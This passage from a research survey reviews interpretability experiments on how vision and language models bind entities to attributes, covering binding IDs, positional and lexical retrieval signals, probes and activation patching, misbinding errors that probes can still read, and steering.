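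Some proposed causes of human errors don't apply to models. Henderson and McClelland attribute many illusory conjunctions to crowding and the attentional "shadow", both of which depend on where the centre of vision is. Standard vision encoders have no such centre, because they divide the whole image into patches of the same size. If Henderson and McClelland are right, even a close match between human and model error rates would be partly a coincidence.

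Models also have sources of error that people don't share. Frontera Del Valle asked Qwen3-VL-4B where an object was in each of 200 photographs, always with the same nine positions as options. The model was right 68.5% of the time when the options were in words, such as "top-left", and 20.0% of the time when they were pixel coordinates. Guessing would give 11.1%. When the question gave the position and the model had to name the object there, using coordinates instead of words lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points. Most of the errors with coordinate options therefore came from the answer format rather than from what the model saw.

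A model's choice of colour words can also make correct binding look like a failure. Frontera Del Valle found that five models each divided the same range of colours into names differently. If a model calls an orange car red and there is a red car beside it, a test like Xu and colleagues' counts the answer as a misbinding, even though the model may have kept every colour with the right car.

A wrong colour can thus come from the encoder, from a faulty location, or from the choice of words at the end. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) adds that the encoder may have the pairing but the model may then lose it when merging the patches into one vector. People's errors may have similarly varied causes. *A flexible Bayesian non-parametric mixture model reveals multiple dependencies of swap errors* (2025) notes that people could swap items in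 visual memory while taking them in, storing them or recalling them. Earlier research mostly blamed storage and recall, but the new analysis suggests that the first stage matters too.

Researchers have not yet tested people and models under the same conditions. Wick proposes showing people the search displays only briefly, to see whether their results become more like the models'. To compare misbinding, people and models would both have to report the colour and shape of every object in the same displays, with some colours left out so that researchers could estimate the rate of guessing. Varying spacing and colour similarity separately would fill two of the gaps in the table.

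## Intervention experiments on how language models link entities to attributes

A vision model can use an object's location to connect its colour with its shape. A language model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" has only a string of words, so it needs another way to connect "pie" with "Ann". Researchers have looked for this mechanism mainly through interventions such as activation patching.

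### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a language model marks each pair with a binding ID, a tag that doesn't depend on what the pair is about. The model adds the tag to the vector at each word:

| Word | What its vector contains |
|---|---|
| Pete | Pete + first name tag |
| jam | jam + first food tag |
| Ann | Ann + second name tag |
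| pie | pie + second food tag |

If a text says that Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie, the name tag and food tag of each pair are different vectors, but the model can match them. To answer "Who loves pie?", it would find the tag at "pie", look for the name with the matching tag and output "Ann". The tags would be the same if the text began with Tim and tea instead of Pete and jam.

Frady and colleagues describe tags that multiply an object's features, whereas a language model only has to add a binding ID, because each word has its own vector. Summing all four vectors would lose the pairing, as any additive code does.

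### Swapping words and tags

Feng and Steinhardt ran their main tests on LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, using texts about people and the countries they live in. Their questions named a person and asked for the country, which is like asking "What does Pete love?" rather than "Who loves pie?" in the running example. This difference later turned out to matter. They write that a model "believes" a text when its answers agree with the text, but explain that the word is only shorthand.

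In one test, the researchers replaced the activations at "jam" with those at "ale" from a second text, such as "Joe loves ale, Tim loves tea." They did this in every layer and kept the activations at later words fixed. If the vectors at "ale" contain only the word's meaning and the first food tag, the model should now answer that Pete loves ale and that Ann still loves pie. If they contained the name "Joe" instead, nothing would match a question about Pete. The model answered as the tag hypothesis predicts. When the researchers replaced the name too, the model linked Joe to ale and had no clear preference when asked about Pete.

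In a second test, the researchers altered the position information so that the activations at "Pete" appeared to come from Ann's place in the text, and vice versa. If the model paired words by their distance or place, its answers should have switched. Moving the names made almost no difference. Moving the foods had a small effect, but this was because the model generally favored whichever food came later, regardless of whose it was.

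Feng and Steinhardt ran the most direct test by changing the tags themselves. They used 500 samples to estimate the average difference between the activations at the second attribute and those at the first. Averaging cancels most of the meaning of particular words and leaves the difference between the tags. Adding this difference at "jam" and subtracting it at "pie" should swap the two food tags. The table shows how often the answers still matched the original text.

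| Edit | "What does Pete love?" | "What does Ann love?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the food tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the name tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Use random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

The score compares only the two attributes in the text, so an edit that merely damaged the model would have lowered accuracy to about 50%. A score near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's attribute, so Feng and Steinhardt could make it misbind. Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers, as expected if the tags only have to match.

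The tags also vary continuously. When the researchers chose the tags for two entity-attribute pairs in LLaMA-13B, the model could distinguish the pairs if their tags were far apart, but was close to guessing if the tags were similar. The model could therefore confuse two people with very different names if it gave them similar tags.

To test whether a model uses the same tags for different kinds of text, Feng and Steinhardt took texts with three entity-attribute pairs and replaced their tags with tags from other texts. Accuracy was 88% with tags from the same task, 71% with tags from descriptions of coloured shapes and 47% with tags from short biographies, compared with 33% for guessing. Some of the tagging system is therefore shared across tasks. The tag swaps worked better in larger models of both families they tested, LLaMA and Pythia. However, in one question-answering task the model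 used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

### Moving along the list

"Ann" is the second name in the example and "pie" is the second food, so a binding ID might simply be an item's place in its list. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found evidence for this in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. Their finding is compatible with the position test above because Feng and Steinhardt moved activations that already had their tags, so order could still determine which tag a word gets.

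Dai and colleagues used lists that put seven objects in seven boxes, one clause per object. One list starts with "The coffee is in Box Z", and after the last clause the model must complete "Box Z contains the". They collected the activations at the box's letter in this final sentence and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction corresponded to the box's place in the list.

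They then moved the activation at "Z" along this direction in equal steps. In the running example, one step from "Pete" should make the model answer that Pete loves pie. The objects in one of their lists were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. With one to six steps, the model put these in Box Z:

stone, map, map, string, watch, meat

Only the coat is missing. According to Dai and colleagues, such repeats and gaps occur because each place in the list covers a range of values, so a step can fall short of the next range or jump over it.

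To test whether the direction encoded the number of words before the box, the researchers put filler of different lengths, such as "I will find out that", in front of the list. The value along the direction correlated strongly with the box's place in the list but hardly correlated with the length of the filler.

In another check, Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes were unrelated, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The positions of the first object and first box along this direction still corresponded almost as closely as before. The direction therefore mainly encodes order, and matching positions don't mean that the model represents the apple as being in the box.

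### Position, content and pointers

Two pairs are enough to show that a model uses list order, but not to show how well this works in a longer text. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) examined lists of up to 20 clauses in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They found that models combine three signals to retrieve an answer:

- **Positional:** "pie" is in the second clause, so return the name in the second clause.
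- **Lexical:** return the word that is stored together with the word in the question.
- **Reflexive:** follow a pointer to "Ann" that the model stored earlier at "pie".

The model can use the lexical signal to answer "What does Ann love?", because the position of "pie" can hold the name "Ann", but not "Who loves pie?", because information moves only forwards and the position of "Ann" can't hold a later word. To answer the second question, the model can instead store a pointer to "Ann" at the position of "pie", retrieve the pointer when it reads the question, and use it to find "Ann".

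In ordinary text, all three signals lead to the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by patching between two texts with different pairings. Here is a version for the running example:

*Source text: Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie, Joe loves ale, Tim loves tea. Who loves pie?*

*Target text: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. Who loves tea?*

The researchers would save the vector at the last token of the source text, just before the layer where the model retrieves its answer, and copy it into the run on the target text.

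| If the copied vector carries | The model looks for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A position | The second clause | Joe |
| The word in the question | The clause with "pie" | Pete |
| A pointer to the answer | "Ann" | Ann |
| Nothing that matters | The clause with "tea" | Tim |

The experiments covered nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 clauses, the positional signal determined the answer almost alone at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma-2-2B, one of the smaller models. Many of the answers that matched none of the signals came from clauses near the one the positional signal indicated, so that signal was still present but less precise. The lexical and reflexive signals partly compensated, with the reflexive signal dominant when the answer came first in its clause and the lexical signal dominant when it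 came last.

This may explain why the model treated "ale" as Pete's when Feng and Steinhardt replaced "jam" with an "ale" from Joe's clause. A lexical signal would have counted against this because the names didn't match, but with only two pairs, every clause is at one end of the list, where the positional signal is strongest.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the balance in a formula. If the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to clauses *p*, *l* and *r*, the score for choosing clause *i* is

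*w*₁ · *N*(*i*; *p*, *σ*²) + *w*₂ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*₃ · [*i* = *r*]

*N* is a bell curve centred on *p*, and it is wider for clauses in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights *w*₂ and *w*₃ can differ from clause to clause. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B had a similarity of about 0.95 to the model's output probabilities. A version with only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than treating all clauses as equally likely (0.50).

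For questions whose answer comes first in the clause, like "Who loves pie?", removing the reflexive term lowered the similarity to 0.69, while removing the lexical term left it at 0.94. These figures describe which signal the model follows when the three disagree, not how much it needs each one in normal text, where any of them might be sufficient.

The reflexive signal is the hardest to establish, because a vector carrying a pointer to "Ann" and one already carrying the answer "Ann" would have the same effect in this design. To separate the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used source texts whose answer didn't occur in the target text. A vector carrying the answer should still make the model give it, but a pointer would have nothing to refer to. The vector from the layer just before retrieval didn't make the model give the missing answer, but the vector from one layer later did. This is good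 evidence that the earlier vector held a pointer.

Adding up to 500 tokens of filler between clauses weakened the lexical signal and made the model rely slightly more on position, even though its positional information also became less precise for the earlier clauses.

These experiments show what the final vector carries, but the model also has to compare it with the earlier words. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) studied this comparison in attention queries and keys in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. In heads of Llama-3.1-8B that tended to attend to the correct box among nine, the part encoding list order had only two or three dimensions, while the part encoding the object's identity usually had nine or ten. The researchers swapped these parts between the keys of the correct box and another box. Swapping either part moved some of the attention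 to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it.

### Why models differ

The balance between signals depends on how a model represents word order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied models that apply rotary position embedding in every layer. This standard method adjusts queries and keys according to their positions, and many newer models vary it from layer to layer. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching tests on 22 models. The positional signal was the largest of the three in all 13 models that apply the method uniformly, while the lexical or reflexive signal was larger in all nine that vary it. Position accounted for 65% of the classified answers in Qwen2.5-72B but only 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

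These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that were identical in size and training. One used rotary embedding in every layer, and another used it only in layers that attend to nearby text. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones was 0.30 in the first model and 0.14 in the second. Probes recovered an item's place in the list less accurately in the second model (83% against 95%), but recovered the object paired with it equally well in both.

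The second model was much better at finding several relevant items in a long text, but worse at picking one item out of a group of similar ones. In one test, the models had to give the value attached to one of four keys, each made of four words. When the keys had no words in common, the second model was right 88% of the time, compared with 97% for the model with rotary embedding throughout. When the keys shared two words, the scores were 57% and 85%. A model that finds things by their content should have this weakness, for the same reason that similar shapes interfere in Smolensky's matrices. But the comparison involves only a few small models, and the designs could affect accuracy in other ways too.

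Training data also affects how a network links entities to attributes. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch and tried to swap their binding IDs. The swap reversed the answer every time in a transformer trained on a large vocabulary, but only 23% of the time in one trained on five words. It also worked every time in a simpler network without attention. Apparently, a network trained on few words can learn particular combinations, while a varied vocabulary pushes it towards tags that work for any word.

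### Several facts about one person

A single number per pair isn't enough if the text has more than one kind of fact. Suppose it reads "Pete loves jam and hates tea. Ann loves pie and hates ale." A tag that connects "pie" with Ann doesn't specify whether she loves or hates it. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) argue that models use two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation:

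| | Relation 1 (loves) | Relation 2 (hates) |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1 (Pete) | jam | tea |
| Entity 2 (Ann) | pie | ale |

The vector at "pie" would then contain the pair (2, 1). Dai and colleagues wrote texts that gave several facts about each of several people or objects, covering five subjects such as cities and occupations. They fitted a linear regression to predict the two numbers from the activations at each attribute in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. A few dimensions were enough for a nearly perfect fit, and the attributes formed a rough grid when plotted in the best two dimensions.

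The researchers tested whether the models use this grid by moving an attribute's activation to many points on it and asking the question that the attribute answered. The attribute scored highest when its activation was in its own cell, and the score fell smoothly as the activation moved away. Larger disturbances within the grid's dimensions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbances in random dimensions had little or no effect.

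In a further test, they edited only the question, not the facts. Their questions gave an example instead of naming the relation, as in "like Pete to jam, Ann to?", so that the model couldn't find the answer by matching the wording. The correct answer is "pie". Raising the relation number at "jam" from 1 to 2 should make the model treat jam as something Pete hates and favour "ale". Edits to the relation number and to the entity number, which in this example is at "Ann", both lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer expected after the edit.

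The grid was fairly stable when Dai and colleagues removed or reordered some of the facts about the second and third entities but left the first entity's facts unchanged. A regression fitted to the altered texts still predicted the numbers in the original texts well (an *R*² of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect). The relation number therefore seems to follow the order in which the text first introduces the relations, not their order in later sentences.

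However, the numbers do have some content. Attributes with similar relations, such as jobs that a person "hates" and "dislikes", had similar vectors in the grid's dimensions. A model might therefore confuse what Ann loves with what she likes more easily than with what she hates, though this experiment didn't measure such errors.

The grid also shifts from subject to subject. A regression fitted to texts about cities may do poorly on texts about occupations. Dai and colleagues improved the fit by adding a translation vector, the average difference between the activations for the two subjects, computed separately for each cell. They concluded that the grids have a consistent relationship. But separate vectors move the average of each cell to the right place whatever the original arrangement was, so a better fit is almost guaranteed. A single vector that worked for every cell would be much stronger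 evidence. Anyone who wants to read the numbers in a new kind of text would also first need labelled examples of that kind.

### What swapping adds to decoding

A probe can recover a fact from a position where the model doesn't use it. In an example from *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a text assigns colours to two entities. At the position of one entity, probes recovered the other entity's colours almost as well as its own, with a gap of only 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model. This gap disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that the model rereads the pairing from the source when a question requires it, rather than carrying it forward. Similarly, Bogdan and Lindsey decoded copies of the previous character's traits, but the model didn't rely on these copies when asked who had a trait.

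Interventions can show which decodable information determines the model's answer. They also come closer to meeting the standard for a belief about a particular entity. Replacing the activations at "jam" meets this standard fairly well, because it changes the answer about Pete but not the answer about Ann. It still doesn't show that the model takes the sentence to be true, since the model could use the same tags for fiction.

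A successful intervention is weaker evidence about the exact form of the code. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) built patches from Smolensky's role-filler structure and found that they had nearly the same effects in OLMo-2-13B as ordinary patches. This shows that the structure captures what matters for the output. But any scheme, including one that adds tags, would pass the same test if it approximated the activations closely enough.

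### Artificial texts and unusual activations

Most of these experiments used templated text, in which every clause has the same form and the answer is a single word. Dai and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase some of their texts to make them more natural, and tried a collection of real documents. In the real documents, they could find the grid when the passages resembled the examples they had used to fit it.

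In most of the texts, the facts also stay the same. When a fact changes, as when Pete gives Ann his jam, the model has to update a pairing as well as retrieve it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) notes that earlier research on binding in pretrained models left out such changes. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) later proposed a mechanism for them.

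All of the models are open, and the largest has 72 billion parameters. Enouen and Galhotra found differences between designs, so the strongest current models may not use the same mixture of signals.

A more basic worry is that editing may create activations the model would never produce itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) repeated Feng and Steinhardt's tag edits and found that the edited activations differed more from natural ones than natural ones differ from each other. This difference is harmless if it lies in directions that later layers ignore, but misleading if it triggers computations that never happen in normal use and still produce the expected answer.

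Some experiments in this section are more exposed to this problem than others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied whole vectors that the model had produced, so only their combination with the rest of the text was new. Dai and colleagues' steps along the list are riskier. According to the formula and settings they give for Llama2-7B, the edit quadruples the activation's existing component in the order subspace before adding any steps.

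In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often an edit to a model's activations succeeds for the wrong reason. They gave four language models hidden pathways that had no effect on the normal test prompts but could respond to unusual activations. They then used an optimiser to search for edits that would switch a pronoun between "he" and "she". Between 81% and 100% of the successful edits worked mainly through the kinds of hidden pathway that were easiest to detect. The distance between the edited activation and natural ones was little help in identifying these edits.

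The results for models without added pathways were more reassuring. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on individual units being active outside their normal range, but in Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one type of optimised search on a task about singular and plural verbs. Liu and Chen didn't test binding, and their check can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range.

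Feng and Steinhardt's tag swaps are less open to this objection than an optimised search, because they come from simple averages and nobody selected them for producing the desired answer. The double swap also counts in their favour. If swapping the food tags worked only by triggering an abnormal computation, a second unusual edit, at the names, would be unlikely to bring accuracy back to 97% or more.

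## Language models' misbindings and what their activations hold at the time

Feng and Steinhardt made LLaMA-30B misbind by swapping its tags, but language models also misbind without intervention. If a probe can still recover the right pairing from the activations in those cases, it's unclear whether the probe's output or the model's answer is a better guide to what the model believes.

### Two people and one object

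Bogdan and Lindsey found a kind of sentence that many capable models misread:

*Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks.*

The model then has to complete "Alice is the one who prepares" with one word. The answer, "food", is obvious to a person. The likely difficulty for a transformer is that information moves only forwards. At "Alice prepares", the model hasn't yet read what she prepares, so it can't store that fact until it reaches "food". The same is true of what Bob consumes, so the sentence pushes the model to store both pairings at one position.

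Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 100 such texts and asked all four possible questions about each. They also tested two controls that state the same facts without this pressure. The separated control gives each fact its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). The flipped control puts the object first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"), so the model can store Alice's part at "Alice" and Bob's part at "Bob".

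Most models were almost perfect on the separated control and did much better on the flipped control than on the original sentences. On the originals, Qwen3-32B was barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also regularly made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models tested, were right most consistently. The stronger model in each family always did better, so models released since then probably do well too.

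A model can score 75% on this test after losing half of the pairings, so even that score isn't a success. Suppose the model stores only the nearer pairing at each object, namely that Bob consumes food and Alice consumes drinks. It answers those two questions correctly and has to guess on the other two, where it will be right half the time.

The results fit the idea that two pairings compete for one position, but Bogdan and Lindsey didn't trace these particular errors inside a model. Sentences in which two subjects share a final object are also rarer in ordinary text than either control, so unfamiliar grammar could explain part of the difference. The models had to answer immediately, whereas a model that reasons in writing can first restate the facts in separate sentences, which turns the hard version into the easy one.

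### Two slots at one position

A position can hold facts about more than one entity, though the sentence test might suggest otherwise. As Qwen3-32B processed the text about the eight characters described earlier, its vectors held the traits of both the current character and the previous one.

An ordinary probe has one set of weights for each trait, so it can give only one reading of a vector, whichever character the researcher is interested in. Bogdan and Lindsey's multi-slot probe has four sets of weights, which they call slots. For each character, it also has a router, a small classifier that computes how much each slot should count:

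trait of character *e* = softmax(*α*₁*W*₁*h* + *α*₂*W*₂*h* + *α*₃*W*₃*h* + *α*₄*W*₄*h*)

Here *h* is the model's vector, each *W* is one slot's weights for the 15 possible traits, and the *α*'s are the router's outputs for character *e*, which sum to 1. The researchers trained all the parts together on 10,000 texts, using the vectors from layer 45 of 64 at the full stops. They didn't assign roles to the slots, but one came to specialise in the current character and another in the previous one.

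The probe had to name the trait of every character described so far. Its overall accuracy was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. A probe that read only the current character's trait and guessed the others would score about 27%, and one that also read the previous character's trait would score about 46%. The first two slots therefore seem to recover little more than these two characters' traits. The later slots mostly help with characters described earlier, especially the first in the text, whose trait remained decodable long afterwards.

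The weights of the current and previous slots had a correlation of only 0.11. The slots also differed in which traits they represented as similar, so one isn't simply a rotated copy of the other. In another experiment, the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. The slots still followed the current and previous characters, and none consistently represented the user or the assistant. The results were similar when the user and assistant described themselves, so there was no sign that these models keep facts about the user in a fixed place.

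### A copy that the model uses for some questions

After decoding the previous character's trait, Bogdan and Lindsey tested what the model does with it. They used short lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and changed the activations at either Alice's sentence or Bob's.

For some questions, the model used the information about Alice that was present at Bob's sentence. When asked who came after Alice, it changed its answer if the researchers patched the sentences that followed the relevant characters. When asked whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits, it was more likely to say yes if they added a direction for "the previous character is uncool" at the word "cool".

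Direct questions gave a different result. In one test, Alice was funny and nobody was tall. The researchers copied activations from a text in which Alice was tall, then asked whether the list included anyone tall. Patching Alice's sentence pushed the model towards "yes", while patching Bob's had almost no effect. In the other test, the model had to name the tall character, and the researchers copied activations from a text in which Alice and Carol had swapped traits. Patching Alice's and Carol's sentences changed the name it gave, but patching the sentences after them didn't.

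The naming test alone might show only that the model uses the original when the original and the copy disagree. The test for whether anyone was tall is harder to explain this way. One sign of a tall character anywhere in the list should be enough for a "yes", but the patched copy at Bob's sentence had almost no effect.

The model uses the copy to relate two characters but not to recall a fact about one of them, so "decodable but unused" is too simple a description.

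### Reading the right answer during an error

In these patching tests, the model normally had access to the right answer. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, examined trials on which a model was wrong. They gave 16 open models, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word. After 64 random filler tokens, the text named one of the nouns and asked for its action. They drew new pairs for every trial so that the model couldn't answer from general knowledge. The list is also long enough for the positional signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe to blur in the middle.

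The researchers trained a probe to read the right action from the vector at the end of the question. They fitted it on one third of the trials, chose the best layer on another third and reported its accuracy on the rest. They excluded two models that made too few errors to measure.

Averaged over the other 14 models, the probe identified the right action on about 32% of the trials that the model got wrong. Picking one of the eight actions in the text at random would be right 12.5% of the time. The difference is 19.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10.1 to 29.6. Ravulapalli and colleagues call these errors legible failures.

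The probe's accuracy varied widely between models. It was right on 65% of OPT-1.3B's errors and 64% of Pythia-1.4B's, but only 14% of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's. For the two smallest models, it did worse than random picking. The probe tended to be right on a larger share of errors in models that were better at the task.

A probe could beat random picking without reading any pairing. For example, if a model fails mainly on the first noun in the list, a probe that always names the first action will often be right when the model is wrong. To test for such shortcuts, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list the same and asked about each of the eight nouns in turn. A probe that ignored the question would be right one time in eight. The actual probe changed its answer with the question in 15 of the 16 models, with an average accuracy of about 50%. This control appears to include trials that the model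 answered correctly, so it is better evidence that the probe reads pairings in general than that it reads them when the model is wrong. Still, a simple shortcut is unlikely to explain figures as high as 65%.

Some of the errors may not be misbindings. The model could answer with any of 25 action words, only eight of which were in the text, so a wrong answer could be a word that never appeared there. The overall figure for legible errors doesn't separate these answers from misbindings.

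The probe was also wrong on about two thirds of the errors. Its failures don't prove that the pairing was absent, since a more complex probe might have found it. But sometimes a model does fail to compute what it needs. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports on a task in which models add two numbers that they first have to recall. When DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 got the sum wrong, the two numbers were easier to recover from their activations than when they got it right, but the sum was mostly missing.

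### Steering towards the probe's reading

If the activations contain the right pairing, perhaps researchers can get the model to use it. Ravulapalli and colleagues tried this on eight models, using lists of six pairs and 256 tokens of filler that resembled code. For each action, they averaged the model's vectors over trials where that action was correct. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the model's vector away from the average for its own answer and towards the average for the probe's reading:

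new *h* = *h* + 0.5 · ‖*h*‖ · *u*

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of the original vector and *u* is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the push. The researchers didn't need to know the right answer to do this. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 0.168 on average (with a 95% interval from 0.066 to 0.280).

The table also shows what happened when they pushed towards the known right answer or in a random direction. The last column gives the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct when they used the probe's reading.

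| Model | Accuracy | Errors fixed: probe's reading | Errors fixed: known answer | Errors fixed: random direction | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% → 75.2% | 67% | 94% | 8% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% → 69.3% | 65% | 88% | 7% | 79% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% → 76.0% | 63% | 96% | 3% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% → 47.2% | 29% | 54% | 6% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% → 41.5% | 31% | 94% | 5% | 64% |
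| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% → 28.7% | 10% | 18% | 2% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% → 90.7% | 38% | 100% | 4% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% → 89.7% | 52% | 100% | 18% | 94% |

The random pushes fixed few errors, so the direction of the push matters. But in most of these models, pushing towards an action is an effective way to make the model output it, whether or not the model had kept the pairing. The results therefore don't show that the model had a belief that the push helped it express.

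*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), a follow-up study of models at different stages of training, supports this interpretation. It reports that early in Pythia-1.4B's training, steering towards the known answer already fixed 239 of 298 errors, while steering towards the probe's reading fixed only 56. Steering could therefore produce many right answers that the probe had failed to read. By the end of training, the figures were 241 and 174 of 271. The gain from steering is evidence that the probe's reading is often better than the model's answer, which is useful for correcting the model but weaker than evidence about how the model normally works.

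### A belief or a runner-up?

It's tempting to say that a model with a legible error "knows" the right answer and fails to say it. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple example of why this may be wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and the model gives them these scores:

| Right answer | Score for A | Score for B | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 | A |
| B | 0 | −1 | A |

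The model always answers A because B's score is never the highest. But B's score is higher when B is right than when A is right, so anyone who sees the scores can work out the right answer. A probe on the model's final vector could therefore be correct on every error even though no information was lost before the output.

The probe's success on errors may therefore partly reflect answers that the model nearly chose. Ravulapalli and Chadha examined 272 errors by the fully trained Pythia-1.4B on lists of six pairs, and the probe was right on 225 of them. On 78 of those 225, the model had given the right action at least a one-in-six chance among the six in the list, so it was a serious candidate. On the other 147, the model had given it a lower chance.

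They also compared a decoder that used the final vector with one that used only the model's scores, testing both on texts worded differently from those used in training. On the errors, the final-vector decoder was right 14% of the time and the scores decoder 18%. The difference wasn't reliable, and there was no sign that the final vector contains more information than the scores. But this is a weak test, because both decoders performed close to the 17% expected from picking one of the text's six actions at random.

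Whichever explanation is right, disagreement between the probe and the model can be used as a warning that the answer might be wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues found that this warning separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence did. However, it had no reliable advantage over the entropy of the model's scores, which measures how evenly the scores are spread and doesn't require a probe.

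### Where the finding may not apply

The models in *Legible Failures* are small and mostly old, the lists are artificial, and every answer is a single token. The two most accurate models made too few errors to estimate how often those errors were legible. The steering results also depend on the setup. In a second implementation with a fixed layer, steering towards the probe's reading fixed at most 19% of errors in four small models from outside the Pythia family. Even steering towards the known answer fixed no more than 38%.

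The most important limit may be that the pairs in the main test never changed. When a later instruction replaced a pair, the probe's accuracy on Pythia-1.4B's errors was close to the random baseline. Such changes are common in real text and cause many errors. *Unable to Forget* (2025) gave models texts that repeatedly changed a key's value, then asked for the latest value. Accuracy fell steadily towards zero with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the models mostly answered with earlier values.

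An outdated value creates a similar problem for reading beliefs, although it isn't strictly a misbinding, because it once belonged to the right entity. A probe that recovers "Greg is a nurse" also needs to show whether the model represents this as true now or only as true earlier in the text.

### Restating the pairing

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, also studied errors in which the right answer seems to be available. In their main task, a model reads a text that assigns one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with long stretches of filler after each, and must then give the value of KEY1. They distinguished failures to give any of about 50 candidate words, such as producing punctuation instead, from answers that give the wrong candidate, which they call binding errors.

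With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered only about 20% of questions correctly in the probing experiment. When it chose a wrong candidate, a probe on its final layer identified the right word 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing among all the candidates. The probe's accuracy fell to 39% with 512 tokens of filler.

The comparison with 2% makes the result look stronger than it is. The text assigns only two values, so a probe that detected both words but not their keys could be right half the time. As Karim and colleagues describe the task, the question is also always about the first key, so a probe could learn to name the first value without representing which key it belongs to. In another task, the text gives one key several values in turn, and the correct answer is the first. With three values, as in their example, picking one at random would be right a third of the time,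 and the probe was right on 35% of errors. These results show that the right word is often still decodable, but the changed-question control is much stronger evidence that the model has kept the pairing.

The researchers also made wrong candidates more likely by inserting the competing word into the filler 12 times. With these decoys and 1,024 tokens of filler, 97% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors were wrong candidates. When the filler was a single repeated token, accuracy was still zero but none of the errors were wrong candidates. Whether this model's failures at long distances are misbindings therefore depends on what the filler contains.

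With 1,024 tokens of filler, restating the true pairing every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The model also reached 76% on the task with several values for one key. With 2,048 tokens of filler, the restatements raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 0% to 85% on the main task but barely helped it on the multiple-value task, where it often stopped giving candidate words at all.

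These recoveries show that the model can answer when the pairing is restated near the question, but not that it had kept the original pairing, because the restatement supplies the answer again. The restatement also adds copies of the right word, which could offset the decoys even if the model ignored the keys. Karim and colleagues designed controls for this that replaced the restatement with an irrelevant statement or a wrong pairing, but didn't report the results.

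Ravulapalli and colleagues ran a similar control. Writing the probe's reading into the text just before the question raised accuracy by 0.205 on average across six models, while writing in a wrong pairing in the same format lowered it by 0.096. The restatement's content therefore matters, not just its format. Their method also didn't require anyone to know the right answer, so it's better evidence that the activations still held something useful.

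Karim and colleagues place the failure at the final step, where the model turns its internal state into an answer, but their patching results suggest that the problem starts somewhat earlier. When they copied the output of one late attention layer in Gemma-2-2B-it from runs with random filler into runs with decoys, the right answer recovered 36% of its lost advantage over its competitor. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, so the model was probably retrieving too much of the wrong word as well as choosing badly between the words it had retrieved.

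### Who does what

The studies so far mostly concern lists of pairs, but the deception example depends on roles. "John told Mary to leave" means Mary should leave, while "John promised Mary to leave" means John will. A model that picks the nearest name will get the first sentence right and the second wrong.

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested 48 such sentences in English, Chinese and German. When Qwen3-14B had to choose between paraphrases, it was right on 96% of the "told" sentences and 58% of the "promised" sentences. A probe identified the right person in every "promised" sentence.

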